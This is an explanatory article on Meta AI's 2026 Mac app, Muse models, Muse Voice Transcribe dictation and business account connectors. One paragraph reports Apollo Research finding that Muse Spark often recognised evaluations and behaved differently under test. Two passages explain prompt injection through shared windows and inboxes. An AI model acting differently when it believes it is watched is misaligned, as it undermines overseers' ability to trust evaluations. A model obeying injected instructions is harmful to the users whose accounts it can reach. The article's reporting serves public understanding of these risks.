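# Meta AI for Mac and Meta's work tools for businesses and creators

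## Meta AI before the Mac app, and what Meta launched in August 2026

Meta AI is the general-purpose assistant from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A person types or speaks a request, and a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce fluent answers) replies, searches the web or makes an image. Meta introduced the assistant in 2023 as a chatbot inside its social apps. On 19 August 2026, it released a beta Mac app for Meta AI and let the assistant connect to a business's Facebook, Instagram, advertising and Google accounts. Meta wanted small businesses and creators, people who earn a living from what they post, to start using the chatbot for work.

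### From social chatbot to standalone app

Meta gave the assistant its own phone app on 29 April 2025. The app ran on Llama 4, then Meta's newest language model, and was built around spoken conversation and personalisation. MacRumors' *Meta Launches New AI App* (2025) reported that the app remembered facts about the user and picked up others from context. It also drew on what the user had already shared with Meta elsewhere, such as profile details and the kinds of content they engaged with. Meta's 2026 pitch to businesses also relies on personalisation, but uses an account's reach and ad results instead of a person's tastes.

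Meta's first attempt at a consumer AI app went badly. In mid-August 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Consumer AI App Has Persistent Flaws Months After Debut* (2025) called the app "under-personalized and inconsistent" and noted that it had arrived almost two and a half years after OpenAI's ChatGPT. The lack of personalization was the more damaging criticism, because Meta held more personal data than nearly any other company and had promised to use it. The app ran on Llama 4, so these criticisms carry little weight against the 2026 tools, but they do show that a company can own the data without making good use of it.

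### From Llama to the Muse models

Llama 4 also disappointed, and Meta reorganised its AI work in response. According to Fortune (2026), the company paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 and replaced Llama in Meta AI.

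Muse Spark accepts images and text, reasons before answering, and can use other software as it reasons. For hard questions, it has a "Contemplating" mode, in which several copies reason in parallel. Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that the model scored 58% in this mode on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. Meta also reported that its new training recipe reached the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

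Fortune reported that the model scored 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, a test of medical questions, far above Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta listed coding and long-running agent tasks as gaps. The gap in agent tasks matters because Meta wants its AI to take over business chores, which usually involve many steps in a row with nobody checking each one.

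Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July 2026. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, listed coding, video captioning and reasoning among its strengths. On Meta's benchmarks, the model beat Google's latest Gemini release in coding and reasoning. Meta had quickly put the first version into its products. PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag* reported that Muse Spark powered Meta AI in all of the company's apps, and that sessions per user grew by a double-digit percentage after the switch.

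Anyone could download Llama's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it on their own machines. Its replacement, Muse Spark, is closed, and *Life After Llama* treats that change as the main news of its release. At launch, Meta offered Muse Spark through the meta.ai website and the Meta AI app, plus a private preview for selected developers, so businesses that used it were sending their questions to Meta. On launch day, Zuckerberg promised open models in the Muse family, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) noted. Four months later, he was still promising them "soon".

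Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined a near-final version of Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. The model often identified a scenario as a test and reasoned that it should therefore behave honestly. Meta's own follow-up found early signs that this awareness changed the model's behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests, none of them about dangerous capabilities, and the company went ahead with the release. These findings don't show that the model misbehaves with customers, but they do make its good conduct in tests weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

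### What Meta announced on 19 August 2026

Most headlines that day were about the Mac app, which makes it easy to miss that Meta announced two separate things.

The Mac app is the smaller of the two launches. Hall (2026), in *Meta AI is now available as a more capable desktop app*, reported that the version 1.0 beta is 16 megabytes and runs on Macs with Apple's own chips and macOS 15 or later. Users can open Meta AI with a keyboard shortcut, share a window with the assistant, and dictate text into other apps. MacRumors' *Meta AI Launches Mac App With Screen Sharing and Dictation* (2026) described the app as primarily a tool for businesses and content creators.

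Meta also announced that users can now authorise Meta AI to work with their Instagram and Facebook accounts, their Meta ad campaigns and Google Workspace, Google's suite of email, calendar and document tools. These connections do not require a Mac. Thurrott (2026) quoted Meta's statement that they work on meta.ai and in the mobile app as well as on the desktop, and Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* reported the same.

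Once the accounts are connected, a business can ask how its posts and ads have performed or how comparable brands present themselves, and get the answers as slides, documents or spreadsheets. It can also set up recurring tasks, such as a weekly report. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta AI launches for Mac*, read the release as a step towards making money from the assistant, with free users moving to paid plans over time. The app is free, but The Next Web's *Meta launched a Mac app to put its AI to work* noted that Meta has already been adding usage limits to the more advanced features, and that users need a Meta One subscription to lift them.

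### Assistant and agent

Meta's announcements distinguish between an "assistant", which answers questions and drafts material, and an "agent", which also takes actions in other software. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explained that a chatbot helps word a reply to an email, while an agent can in theory receive the email, work out an answer and send it.

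The owner of a bakery that sells cakes through Instagram might ask Meta AI which posts did best last month and request a report every Monday, which is close to a prompt Meta suggests. The assistant would compare reach, likes, shares and saves, find that videos of cakes being iced outperform photographs of bread, and draft a caption for another video. The owner would read the draft, change a word and post it. An agent with the goal "sell more cakes this weekend" might write and publish the caption, answer a café that has emailed for a quote, and order more flour from the supplier's website.

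A poor draft wastes a minute of the owner's time, but if an agent sends the café a wrong quote, the owner may lose money and may learn of the mistake only when the café accepts. Permissions and approval therefore matter much more for agents.

The boundary between assistant and agent is a little unclear. A Monday report that arrives without a fresh request is somewhat like an agent's work, though it only gives the owner a document to read. Still, most of what Meta advertised on 19 August is assistant work, and Hall described window sharing as "context gathering rather than computer control for now." Meta launched its agent three weeks later, on 8 September, with *Introducing Muse* (2026). The agent is called Muse, which is unfortunate because the models already had that name. Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, distinguished the Muse agent, which is a product,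 from Muse Spark, the model that powers it.

### Zuckerberg's memo on personal agents

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already explained the purpose of these products in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), an opinion piece published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July. On 10 August, Meta published *The Future is for Everyone*, a much-discussed memo of about 6,500 words that is the closest thing the company has to a statement of purpose for its AI products.

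In the memo, Zuckerberg predicts that people will be using superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, within a few years. He argues that people disagree about what makes a good life, so each person should direct their own AI and no company or machine should decide for them. He also argues that distributing superintelligence widely would keep people safe by creating a balance of power. For example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they deserved to lose, but courts would become fairer than they are now if everybody had one. Meta's role is to supply billions of people and small businesses with a personal agent that works around the clock on their health, careers, finances and hobbies.

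The lawyer example only works if the lawyers are about equally good. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, but also an auction where people can pay for more computing power. A chain of bakeries could outbid the single shop. Zuckerberg answers that the auction would give everyone the lowest possible price, which would help the shop but not put it on equal terms with the chain.

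For businesses, Zuckerberg forecasts more companies with fewer people in each, and very small teams running firms "at significant scale". He also contrasts Meta with most other labs, which he says build AI for companies and governments. Yet the examples in the memo are mostly domestic. The agent watches Zuckerberg train at the gym, plans recipes for a weekend of baking with a daughter and orders the ingredients. Osmonbekov (2026) noted the contrast with rivals rolling out agents to automate office work, and Ortutay reported that critics derided the memo as fantastical.

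PPC Land, a trade publication for online advertisers, found that "balance of power" appears 23 times in the memo, while "advertising", "Facebook" and "Instagram" never appear, even though ads brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. The omission looks odd because the product that followed nine days later is largely about advertising and those two platforms.

The memo also does not say how Meta would settle conflicts between its own interests and a user's. Zuckerberg defines alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the right goals, as ensuring that agents share "a person's goals and values, not our company's." But if a bakery asks the assistant for advice on its ad budget, the bakery wants customers for as little money as possible, while Meta earns more when the bakery spends more on ads. The memo promises a fully private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information.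 Axios reported that Meta had yet to share any details of this mode when the Mac app came out.

### Product names and dates

Two older Meta products have names that are easy to confuse with Meta AI. Business AI is for a business's customers. Martechvibe's *Meta Expands AI Tools for Advertisers* described it as a ready-made agent that gives product recommendations and sales guidance in ads, in message threads and on the business's own website. According to PYMNTS, it was handling 10 million conversations a week on WhatsApp and Messenger by the first quarter of 2026, up from 1 million at the start of the year. The Meta AI business assistant is for advertisers, and ETCentric's *Meta Boosts AI Ad Tools* reported that Meta would offer it to select small businesses in 2025 and to more of them in 2026.

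| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| Meta AI | Meta's general assistant, on the web, on phones, inside its social apps and on the Mac |
| Muse models | The models behind Meta AI since 2026, beginning with Muse Spark |
| The Muse agent | A separate product that carries out tasks for a user |
| Muse Code | A coding agent for people who write software |
| Meta AI business assistant | A helper for businesses that advertise with Meta |
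| Business AI | A sales agent that answers a business's customers |
| Meta One | A paid subscription that raises usage limits in Meta AI |

In June 2026, Reuters' *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* (2026) covered an agent for businesses' day-to-day operations. On 28 September, Meta (2026) announced Meta Enterprise Platform and said that Chirantan "CJ" Desai was joining to run it. A day later, Meta introduced a version of the Muse agent for small businesses in *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026), a launch post named after the memo.

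| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2025 | Meta AI gets its own phone app, running on Llama 4 |
| June 2025 | Meta buys 49% of Scale AI and hires Alexandr Wang |
| Late 2025 | Meta announces Business AI and the Meta AI business assistant |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark |
| 3 June 2026 | Meta's agent for business operations |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Early August 2026 | Muse Code |
| 10 August 2026 | Zuckerberg's memo |
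| 19 August 2026 | Mac app in beta; account connections on web, phone and Mac |
| 8 September 2026 | The Muse agent, in the United States |
| 28 September 2026 | Meta Enterprise Platform |
| 29 September 2026 | Muse for Small Business |

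## What the Mac app adds: sharing a window and dictating into any app

KNTS pointed out in *Meta AI gets a Mac app that can see your screen* that only window sharing and dictation need the Mac app. Both features save the bakery owner from copying text between a chatbot and the program where the work is. They also depend on macOS permissions much broader than the features themselves.

### The app and its requirements

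Hall found that the app is native, meaning Meta wrote it with Apple's own toolkits for Mac software (AppKit and SwiftUI). It displays richer chat content with WebKit, Safari's browser engine. Many desktop chat apps instead use Electron, which wraps a website in its own copy of a browser and often takes up hundreds of megabytes. Meta's app takes up 16 megabytes, which is too small to contain a large language model. Those models take up many gigabytes, so the app must send each question to Meta's servers and display the answer.

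Meta has not published system requirements, according to KNTS. Hall found the minimum, an Apple chip and macOS 15, by inspecting the beta. Users download the app from Meta's website because it is not in the Mac App Store. Apple requires store apps to run in a sandbox that restricts their access to other programs. This may be why Meta does not offer the app there, since the sandbox would make it hard for the app to read other programs' windows and type into them.

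Pressing Option-Space opens a small text box, or composer, over the current app. ChatGPT's Mac app has used the same shortcut by default, so someone who runs both will probably have to change the shortcut in one of them. Users can hide Meta AI's Dock icon, which makes the shortcut the main way to open the app.

The full window has a sidebar with sections for media, artifacts (documents and other finished work), scheduled tasks and past conversations. An "About Me" section holds personalisation settings. Users can also attach files, generate images and switch between thinking modes. Little of this is new, because the Mac version includes everything in the phone app, according to Social Media Today.

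### How window sharing works

Suppose the bakery owner has written a price list for wedding cakes and wants to know whether customers will understand it. Going by Hall's description, sharing the window would work like this:

1. The owner starts a conversation in Meta AI and attaches the window that contains the price list.
2. If the owner has not yet granted them, macOS asks for two permissions, Screen Recording and Accessibility.
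3. The app reads the text visible in the window and takes a screenshot of it.
4. The owner asks a question, and the app sends the text and the screenshot along with it.
5. Meta AI replies in the conversation, and the price list itself stays as it was.

The app collects both text and an image because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Text read directly from a window is exact, so small type can't cause a price of £185 to be misread as £135. But the text doesn't capture layout, colour or photographs. The screenshot shows that the prices don't line up with the cakes, or that the photograph of the three-tier cake is beside the description of the two-tier one.

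Meta AI receives only what is visible in the shared window. If the price list runs to four pages and the window shows one, Meta AI may give confident advice about the list without having received the other three. The problem is worse with a spreadsheet, where the window might show 40 of 2,000 rows. The owner can scroll and share again, but attaching the whole file is usually better for anything long.

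Hall wrote that the app captures the screenshot "for the next question", so Meta AI receives a snapshot rather than continuous video. If the owner corrects the price list and asks whether it is better, the app presumably needs a new capture. This makes window sharing a poor fit for work that changes by the second, but the app also sends Meta AI less of the owner's screen.

Window sharing is most useful for programs that Meta AI can't otherwise access. A small bakery, for example, probably uses a till system, accounting software and a supplier's ordering page, and Meta hasn't announced connections to any of them. The owner can still open the till's weekly sales report, share the window and ask which cakes are selling. Meta AI gets only the data on that screen, whereas a connection could let it look up earlier weeks.

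iClarified's *Meta Launches Meta AI Mac App With Window Sharing and Dictation* (2026) noted that Google had already released a Mac app for its Gemini assistant earlier that year, with similar window sharing.

### What the two permissions allow

By default, macOS stops an app from accessing the contents of other apps' windows. The Screen Recording permission lets an app capture images of any window, or the whole display, at any time while the app is running. In macOS 15, the same setting can also cover the sound that the Mac plays. The permission applies to the whole app, so attaching one window to a conversation does not limit the app to capturing that window.

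The Accessibility permission goes further. It lets an app read the text, buttons and menus of other programs, and also press buttons, fill in fields and move windows. Apple created it for software such as screen readers and voice-control tools, which help people who can't see the screen or use a mouse. When an app requests the permission, the macOS prompt describes it as control of the computer.

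Meta AI reportedly uses only a small part of this. Hall described it reading text and taking a screenshot of a window the user picked, and Lojo (2026), in *Meta AI Mac App Adds Screen Sharing, Business Tools*, also reported that it can't control the computer directly. So Meta's code sets this limit, and macOS would not enforce it. Meta could add clicking and typing in an update, and a user who had already granted Accessibility would see no new request from macOS.

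None of this is evidence that Meta captures windows users haven't attached. But users who grant the permissions are trusting Meta not to, and MacRumors readers were distrustful. The top-rated comment on the site's launch story, with 54 votes, said the app would be the last thing the commenter ever installed on a Mac.

macOS grants the two permissions separately, and the user can withdraw either one in System Settings. Someone who only wants to dictate has no obvious reason to allow Screen Recording. Someone who does share windows should look at what else is in them first. A screenshot of an inbox includes the names and subject lines of every message in view, and Meta's privacy policy lets the company train its models on interactions with Meta AI.

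### Context gathering and computer control

The Mac app does what Hall calls context gathering, which means it collects material from the screen and gives it to a model to answer a question about it. Computer control adds a loop in which the model receives a screenshot and chooses an action, such as clicking a button, and the software performs the action and takes another screenshot. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the user stops it. Lojo noted that some competing tools already controlled the computer this way when Meta's app came out, and by November 2026 MacRumors was reporting that Google's Gemini could control Mac apps too.

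How much a business loses without computer control depends on the job. The bakery owner might be drafting an ad in Ads Manager, Meta's tool for buying ads, and share the browser window to ask whether the headline works. Meta AI can read the headline, the body text and any budget and audience settings in view, and it can see that the photo cuts off the top of the cake. It might suggest a shorter headline and a different crop. Computer control would add almost nothing here, because the owner wanted an opinion and would want to make the final decision anyway.

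Now suppose the monthly flour bill in a spreadsheet looks too low. The formula in the total cell adds rows 2 to 11 but leaves out row 12, where the owner entered last week's delivery. If the owner has selected the cell, the formula is visible at the top of the window, and Meta AI has enough information to spot the mistake and write a corrected formula. The owner still has to paste it in, which takes five seconds for one cell and gives the owner a chance to check the change. If the same mistake appears in 200 cells on a dozen sheets, the owner still has to do most of the work, because Meta AI can't edit the spreadsheet.

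Publishing a post is different because it requires an action. Meta AI can draft a caption for the video of a cake being iced, but the owner has to copy it into Instagram, check the video and press the button. Computer control could remove those steps, but it could also publish a caption with the wrong price, which customers could screenshot before the owner deletes it. The extra click is worth keeping, at least until the owner has seen the assistant get a lot of captions right.

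An assistant could also publish a post through a connected Instagram account, without controlling the Mac, if the user has authorised it to do so. The Mac app's lack of computer control therefore doesn't limit everything Meta AI might do elsewhere.

Security is another reason for caution. A shared window often contains text that strangers wrote, such as an email or a web page, and an attacker can hide instructions to an AI system in that text, which security researchers call prompt injection. If the attack works, an assistant that only gathers context gives the user a strange or misleading answer, which the user has a chance to notice, but an assistant that controls the computer may click, type or send something before anyone reviews it.

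### How system-wide dictation works

Dictation is the only feature that puts text into other programs. To answer an email, for example, the user clicks in the reply box, holds down a shortcut key and speaks, and the words appear there. Hall reports in *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time voice dictation on Mac* that the shortcut is the Fn key and that it works in any application, including code editors, email and documents. The assistant types what the user says instead of answering it. Because the user chooses every word and where to put it, dictation falls well short of computer control.

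When someone dictates with the Mac app, the audio almost certainly goes to Meta's servers. Meta's speech service for developers works that way. Pipecat's *Meta Speech-to-Text*, a guide for people who build voice software, describes a connection that streams audio to Meta and returns interim text, then final text. The app's small size also suggests that the audio is processed on Meta's servers. *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026), a study of speech recognition on modest hardware, compressed a strong speech model from 2.47 gigabytes to 0.67, which is still about 40 times the size of Meta's whole app. Dictation through Meta AI should therefore need an internet connection.

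Holding a key to dictate lets the user mark the end by letting go. Software that listens continuously has to detect whether a silence means the speaker has finished or is only thinking, and a mistake either cuts the sentence in half or makes the speaker wait.

### Muse Voice Transcribe

On 1 September 2026, less than two weeks after the Mac app came out, Meta released Muse Voice Transcribe, the speech model that now powers the app's dictation. It also powers dictation in Muse Code, Meta's coding agent, and developers can pay to use it in their own products. Like Muse Spark, the model is closed. *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe* (van Weelie, 2026) notes that Meta did not release the weights.

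Muse Voice Transcribe does streaming transcription, which means it produces text while the person is still talking. A batch system waits for the complete recording, which makes transcription easier because the system can use the end of a sentence to interpret the beginning. A streaming system has to produce words before it receives the audio that follows, so it typically sends provisional text (a "partial") and later replaces it with text that will no longer change (a "final").

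Meta trained the model on more than 70 languages and had validated 25 of them at launch. Eastern Mirror's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe with native support for five Indian languages* led with what this meant for Indian users. The model also handles code-switching, where a speaker changes language between sentences or within one. It accepts recordings of more than an hour, and developers can give it keywords or context to help with unusual terms, such as a bakery's "kouign-amann".

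Muse Voice Transcribe varies how long it waits before writing each word, which Meta calls adaptive delay. Suppose the owner says "order more flour for the sourdough". "Flour" and "flower" sound the same, and only the later words show which one the owner meant. A system with a short fixed delay has to choose before "sourdough" arrives. A long fixed delay lets the system get the word right, but makes every other word lag too. With adaptive delay, the model can write "order" almost at once and wait longer before writing "flour". Meta trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and feedback.

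Besides transcribing speech, the model labels who is speaking (diarization) and detects when somebody has finished (endpointing). Meta says that diarization works on recordings with more than 20 voices. According to van Weelie, products often combine three systems for these tasks, and every hand-off adds delay and one more thing that can break. Having one model do all three is useful to a company that builds a telephone agent or a meeting recorder, but it makes little difference to a baker who dictates alone while holding the Fn key.

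Developers pay $3 for 1,000 minutes of audio, or 18 cents an hour. At that price, dictating for half an hour on each of 22 working days would cost about $2 a month, which helps explain why Meta can include dictation in a free app.

### Error rates and the ranking that Meta cites

Meta's main evidence for the model's quality is a ranking. It said that Muse Voice Transcribe was first on the streaming leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, as of 1 September. The leaderboard measures accuracy by word error rate, the usual yardstick for speech recognition. The tester compares the software's transcript with one that a human has checked, and counts the smallest number of changes that would turn the first into the second:

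Word error rate = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) ÷ number of words in the correct transcript

Suppose the owner says "send the café forty croissants on Friday", and the software writes "send to the café fourteen croissants Friday". It inserted "to", substituted "fourteen" for "forty" and deleted "on". That makes three errors in seven spoken words, a word error rate of 43%. The wrong number leaves the café 26 croissants short and the other two errors are harmless, but the formula counts all three equally.

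Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the streaming test in June, three months before Muse Voice Transcribe came out. The models at the time differed a good deal in accuracy and in speed, measured as the time from the end of speech to the final transcript.

| Model, June 2026 | Word error rate | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesia Ink-2 (finds the end of speech itself) | 3.59% | 0.21 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.64% | 0.14 |
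| Cartesia Ink-2 (receives an outside signal) | 3.66% | 0.09 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Realtime | 6.7% | 0.06 |
| Deepgram Flux | 7.36% | 0.02 |
| Soniox Realtime | 11.9% | 0.06 |

If Meta ranked first for accuracy, and the June scores still stood in September, Muse Voice Transcribe must have had an error rate below 3.59%, or about five wrong words in a 150-word email. The top three models in June were within a tenth of a percentage point of one another, so users may not notice much benefit from the first-place model. The difference is bigger between the leading group and the models that made at least twice as many errors.

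Every delay in the table is under a quarter of a second, short enough for dictation. Meta's price is at the low end of the market. In June, rival services charged between $2 and $17 per 1,000 minutes, and the cheapest of them, Soniox, was the least accurate.

The test audio only partly resembles office dictation. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* describes about eight hours of audio from three collections. Half of the score comes from 469 clips of speech like what a voice agent hears, such as a caller reading out an account number. Artificial Analysis keeps these clips private so that developers can't train their models on them. A quarter of the score comes from speeches in the European Parliament, and the last quarter from six company earnings calls, which include technical vocabulary and people talking over one another. The earnings calls were the hardest in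 June. The best model on them got 5.3% of the words wrong, compared with 2.0% for the best model on the parliamentary speeches.

The scoring rules are for English, and the parliamentary speeches are the English subset of a larger collection. First place is therefore very weak evidence of how well the model handles Hindi, or a sentence that switches languages partway through. For those uses, a buyer has to rely on Meta's own validation of the 25 languages.

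The test also misses some mistakes that matter a lot in writing. Before comparing two transcripts, Artificial Analysis converts them to lower case and removes most punctuation and fillers such as "um". It treats "Hello, I'm Dr. Smith. I have twenty-five patients today" as identical to a version with no capitals or full stops. That is sensible for a voice agent, because another program will read the text. But someone dictating a letter to a customer would have to add any missing punctuation by hand, so two models with the same score could create very different amounts of work.

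The way the test measures delay does suit Meta's dictation. For most models, the tester sends a signal when speech ends and then times the wait for the final text. Releasing the Fn key could send the same signal. If it does, and the internet connection is reasonable, the measured delay should be a fair guide to how long a Mac user waits.

### Apple's dictation and dedicated apps

Every Mac comes with free dictation. On Macs with Apple chips, it processes ordinary dictation on the device in many languages, so it works without an internet connection. Meta's app runs only on those Macs, so anyone who can install it already has this private alternative. Meta therefore has to offer better accuracy or wider language support to give people a reason to send their speech to its servers.

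Online dictation is probably somewhat more accurate than local dictation. *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* compared more than 50 configurations and picked NVIDIA's Nemotron Speech Streaming as the best for live English on limited hardware. The recommended version, which stores most of the model's numbers in four bits each, has an average word error rate of 8.20%. As a rough comparison, that would be about 12 errors in a 150-word email, against five for the leading online services. The two figures come from different recordings, though, and Apple's recogniser may do better or worse than Nemotron.

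Meta also competes with companies that specialise in dictation. MENA Startup Digest's *Meta Launches Mac App With System-Wide Dictation and Business AI Tools* named Wispr Flow, Superwhisper and Monologue as similar tools, along with dictation in Google's Gemini app for Mac. Superwhisper can run speech models on the Mac itself, which appeals to people who handle confidential material. Wispr Flow processes speech online, as Meta does, and removes false starts and adds punctuation.

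Word error rate is a bad guide to dictation when an app tidies what the speaker says. In one of the Artificial Analysis clips, a caller gives an account code as "A A C, excuse me, A C C". The test requires a word-for-word transcript, so a model must include the slip and the apology to get full marks. Someone dictating an email wants only the corrected code, so an app that fixed the mistake would produce a better email but lose points on the leaderboard. A more useful test for the bakery owner would be to dictate the same few emails with Apple's tool, Meta's and one of the dedicated apps, and count the corrections each version needs before it is ready to send.

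## Connecting Facebook, Instagram, ad accounts and Google Workspace

Window sharing limits Meta AI to what fits on one screen. A connector removes that limit by linking the assistant to an account in another service, with the user's authorisation. Meta AI can then look up last month's Instagram figures or find a spreadsheet of cake orders without the bakery owner having to export or paste anything. Axios (2026) reported that Meta AI already had access to Gmail and Google Calendar in July 2026, so the August launch mainly added the accounts a business uses for marketing.

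### How authorisation works

Meta has published instructions for connecting a Google calendar. They are for people who own its AI glasses, but the user sets up the connection in the ordinary Meta AI phone app and it applies to the whole account. For the bakery owner, it would work like this:

1. The owner opens the app's settings, chooses "App connections" and picks Google Calendar.
2. The owner signs in to Google.
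3. Google lists the permissions that Meta AI wants, and the owner accepts or refuses.
4. Google issues an access token, a long string of characters that works as a key to the account, but only for those permissions.
5. When the owner asks about Friday's appointments, Meta AI sends the token with its request, and Google returns the events.

The last three steps follow OAuth, the standard Google uses for outside apps. Meta never receives the owner's password, because Google does not share passwords with other companies' apps. The owner can therefore cancel Meta AI's access without changing the password.

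The permissions in step 3, which developers call scopes, determine whether an assistant can only read an account or also change it. According to the French AI company Mistral AI, its own assistant requests one scope to search and read Google Drive files and another to create new ones. It requests full access to Google Calendar because it also changes and deletes events. An owner who connects Meta AI can check Google's permission screen for the same distinction, where "view" means reading, while "edit", "send" or "delete" means that Meta AI could change something.

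Connecting Instagram or an ad account lets Meta AI use data that Meta already has, whereas connecting Gmail gives the company customer emails it may never have had. *Meta lets small businesses plug their own data into Meta AI*, an account of the launch by the marketing agency Relevant Audience, draws this contrast between Meta's own services and Google Workspace. A cautious owner could reasonably connect Instagram first and wait to connect Gmail until there is a clear use for it.

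Outside companies also need a token to access Meta's data. Meta's *Facebook Login for Business* explains how an analytics tool gets one for a Facebook Page, along with the ID of the Instagram professional account linked to that Page. Some people manage several Pages, so the tool may have to have users choose one. An owner with two shops should check which one Meta AI is describing, since an answer about the wrong shop would be hard to spot.

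### Withdrawing access

The owner can end a Google connection from either the Meta AI app or the Google account. The app's "App connections" screen has a Disconnect button for each calendar. In the Google account, the owner can open the list of linked apps, select one and choose "Remove access", according to Google. The Google method is useful for someone who has lost access to the Meta account.

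Disconnecting stops new requests, but it may not delete what Meta AI has already received. Google warns that an outside app may keep that data. Meta's *How to disconnect apps from AI glasses* says that Meta AI removes the associated data when a user disconnects an app, but it covers only connections for the glasses. A presentation that Meta AI made from the data is a separate file and would probably remain until the owner deleted it.

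### What Meta AI can read and change

On Facebook and Instagram, Meta AI can read reach (how many different accounts saw a post), saves (how many people bookmarked it), shares, comments and profile visits. Marketing-Interactive's *Meta AI gets new tools to analyse and optimise ad campaigns* reported that the assistant uses these figures to identify which kinds of content appeal to an audience and to suggest improvements. The Next Web wrote that the assistant could "act on" a business's data, but its examples were suggestions and reports. On that evidence, the connection is read-only in practice, and the owner still has to publish posts.

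Meta AI can also use the ad connection to compare audiences, look for features the most successful ads share, flag ads that people have stopped responding to and suggest where the budget would be more effective. Search Engine Land's *Meta AI can now analyze and optimize Meta Ads campaigns* describes recommendations, although its headline suggests that Meta AI changes campaigns itself. If Meta AI suggests moving £50 from one audience to another, the owner makes the change in Ads Manager.

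Purva (2026) pointed out in *Meta AI Can Now Analyze Meta Ads, Facebook and Instagram Performance* that Meta AI has no connection to Google Ads. Purva was writing for Vaizle, which sells a tool that combines marketing data from several services and so benefits from drawing attention to the gap. The gap is still a problem for a bakery that also buys search ads, because Meta AI might recommend spending more on the best Instagram ad when a Google ad brings in orders at half the cost. The owner could work around this by putting the Google results in a spreadsheet that Meta AI can read.

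The Google Workspace connection covers Gmail, Docs, Sheets and Slides, and Meta AI can also use Google Calendar. These are the most useful additions for a business that already checks its Instagram statistics. A bakery owner, for example, needs both Instagram's viewing figures for cake videos and the spreadsheet of cake orders to decide what to promote.

Meta AI can search a user's Google calendars for events, give their details and add new ones. It retrieves only the calendars the user selected in Google, and Meta stores events from the past few months and the next few. Meta promises not to train its models on calendar data, although Axios reported that its privacy policy allows training on data from business Google accounts.

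Meta AI's abilities in Gmail are less clear. *Meta AI Can Now Manage Your Calendar and Gmail*, a blog post by the software vendor MindStudio, described a demonstration in which the assistant read email, but left open whether it could draft or send messages. Inboxes contain a lot of text from strangers, which could include prompt injections, and these would be more dangerous if the assistant could send messages.

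Meta AI can create documents, spreadsheets and slides, but it may not be able to edit the owner's files in Google. Meta (2026) said in July that it keeps everything the assistant creates in one place, where the user can revisit and share it. Meta AI could save a new spreadsheet in the Mac app's Artifacts section without having permission to change anything in Google Drive.

| Connection | What Meta AI can read | What it can change |
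|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Reach, saves, shares, comments and profile visits | Nothing described at launch; it suggests posts |
| Meta ad campaigns | Results for audiences and ads | Nothing described at launch; it suggests changes |
| Google Calendar | Events in the calendars the user has selected | It can add events |
| Gmail | Messages | Unclear whether it can draft or send |
| Docs, Sheets and Slides | The business's files | It creates new files, but may not be able to edit existing ones |

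These limits may not last. Purva noted that Meta plans more ways for Meta AI to act for businesses, and Social Media Today described the August features as a first step towards automating some of a business's promotion. In July, UC Today's *Meta Pushes Its AI Assistant Beyond Chat With Automated Tasks* (2026) argued that Meta would need to make clear which actions require approval.

Meta gives users finer control elsewhere. When someone connects an outside assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to Meta's services, they can choose between "Read" and "Manage" for each app. The Muse agent also separates read from write access, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse has connected to ad accounts and to Facebook and Instagram analytics since late September, according to Bell's *Meta now has a version of Muse just for small businesses* (2026). With the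 same choice in Meta AI, the bakery owner could let it read the calendar but not add events.

### Who can connect, and where

A user needs a professional Facebook or Instagram account to connect Google Workspace, according to Engadget's *Meta AI now has a dedicated desktop app for Mac* and MacRumors. Instagram provides detailed statistics only to professional accounts, so a bakery that wants to analyse its posts would need one anyway. Someone with a personal Instagram account can switch for free. The requirement matters more to a business that does no marketing on Meta's apps, because it would need a professional account just to ask Meta AI about its Google Workspace documents.

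It's unclear how this rule applies to the older Gmail and Calendar connections. Meta's July examples were domestic, such as checking a calendar to find a free night for a birthday dinner, so the professional-account rule may apply only to the wider set of Workspace tools.

Meta released the July features in "select markets" without naming them, and Relevant Audience noted that the August announcement gave no launch markets either. In July, Meta limited using a calendar with the glasses to English in the United States and said that more countries would follow from September. A later version of the calendar instructions lists English in the United States and Canada. Because these limits apply to the glasses, they are only a rough guide to where the business tools are available. An owner in another country should check which connections the app offers before planning work around them.

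### An invented example: five posts and their save rates

In Meta's sample prompt, a user asks which types of Instagram content worked best over the last month and what to do differently, and requests a report every Monday.

Suppose the bakery published five posts last month and the owner asked Meta AI this question. The figures below are invented. The save rate is the number of saves divided by reach, which is the number of people who saw the post.

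| Post | Format | Reach | Saves | Save rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding croissants | Video | 3,000 | 60 | 2.0% |
| Icing a wedding cake | Video | 2,400 | 72 | 3.0% |
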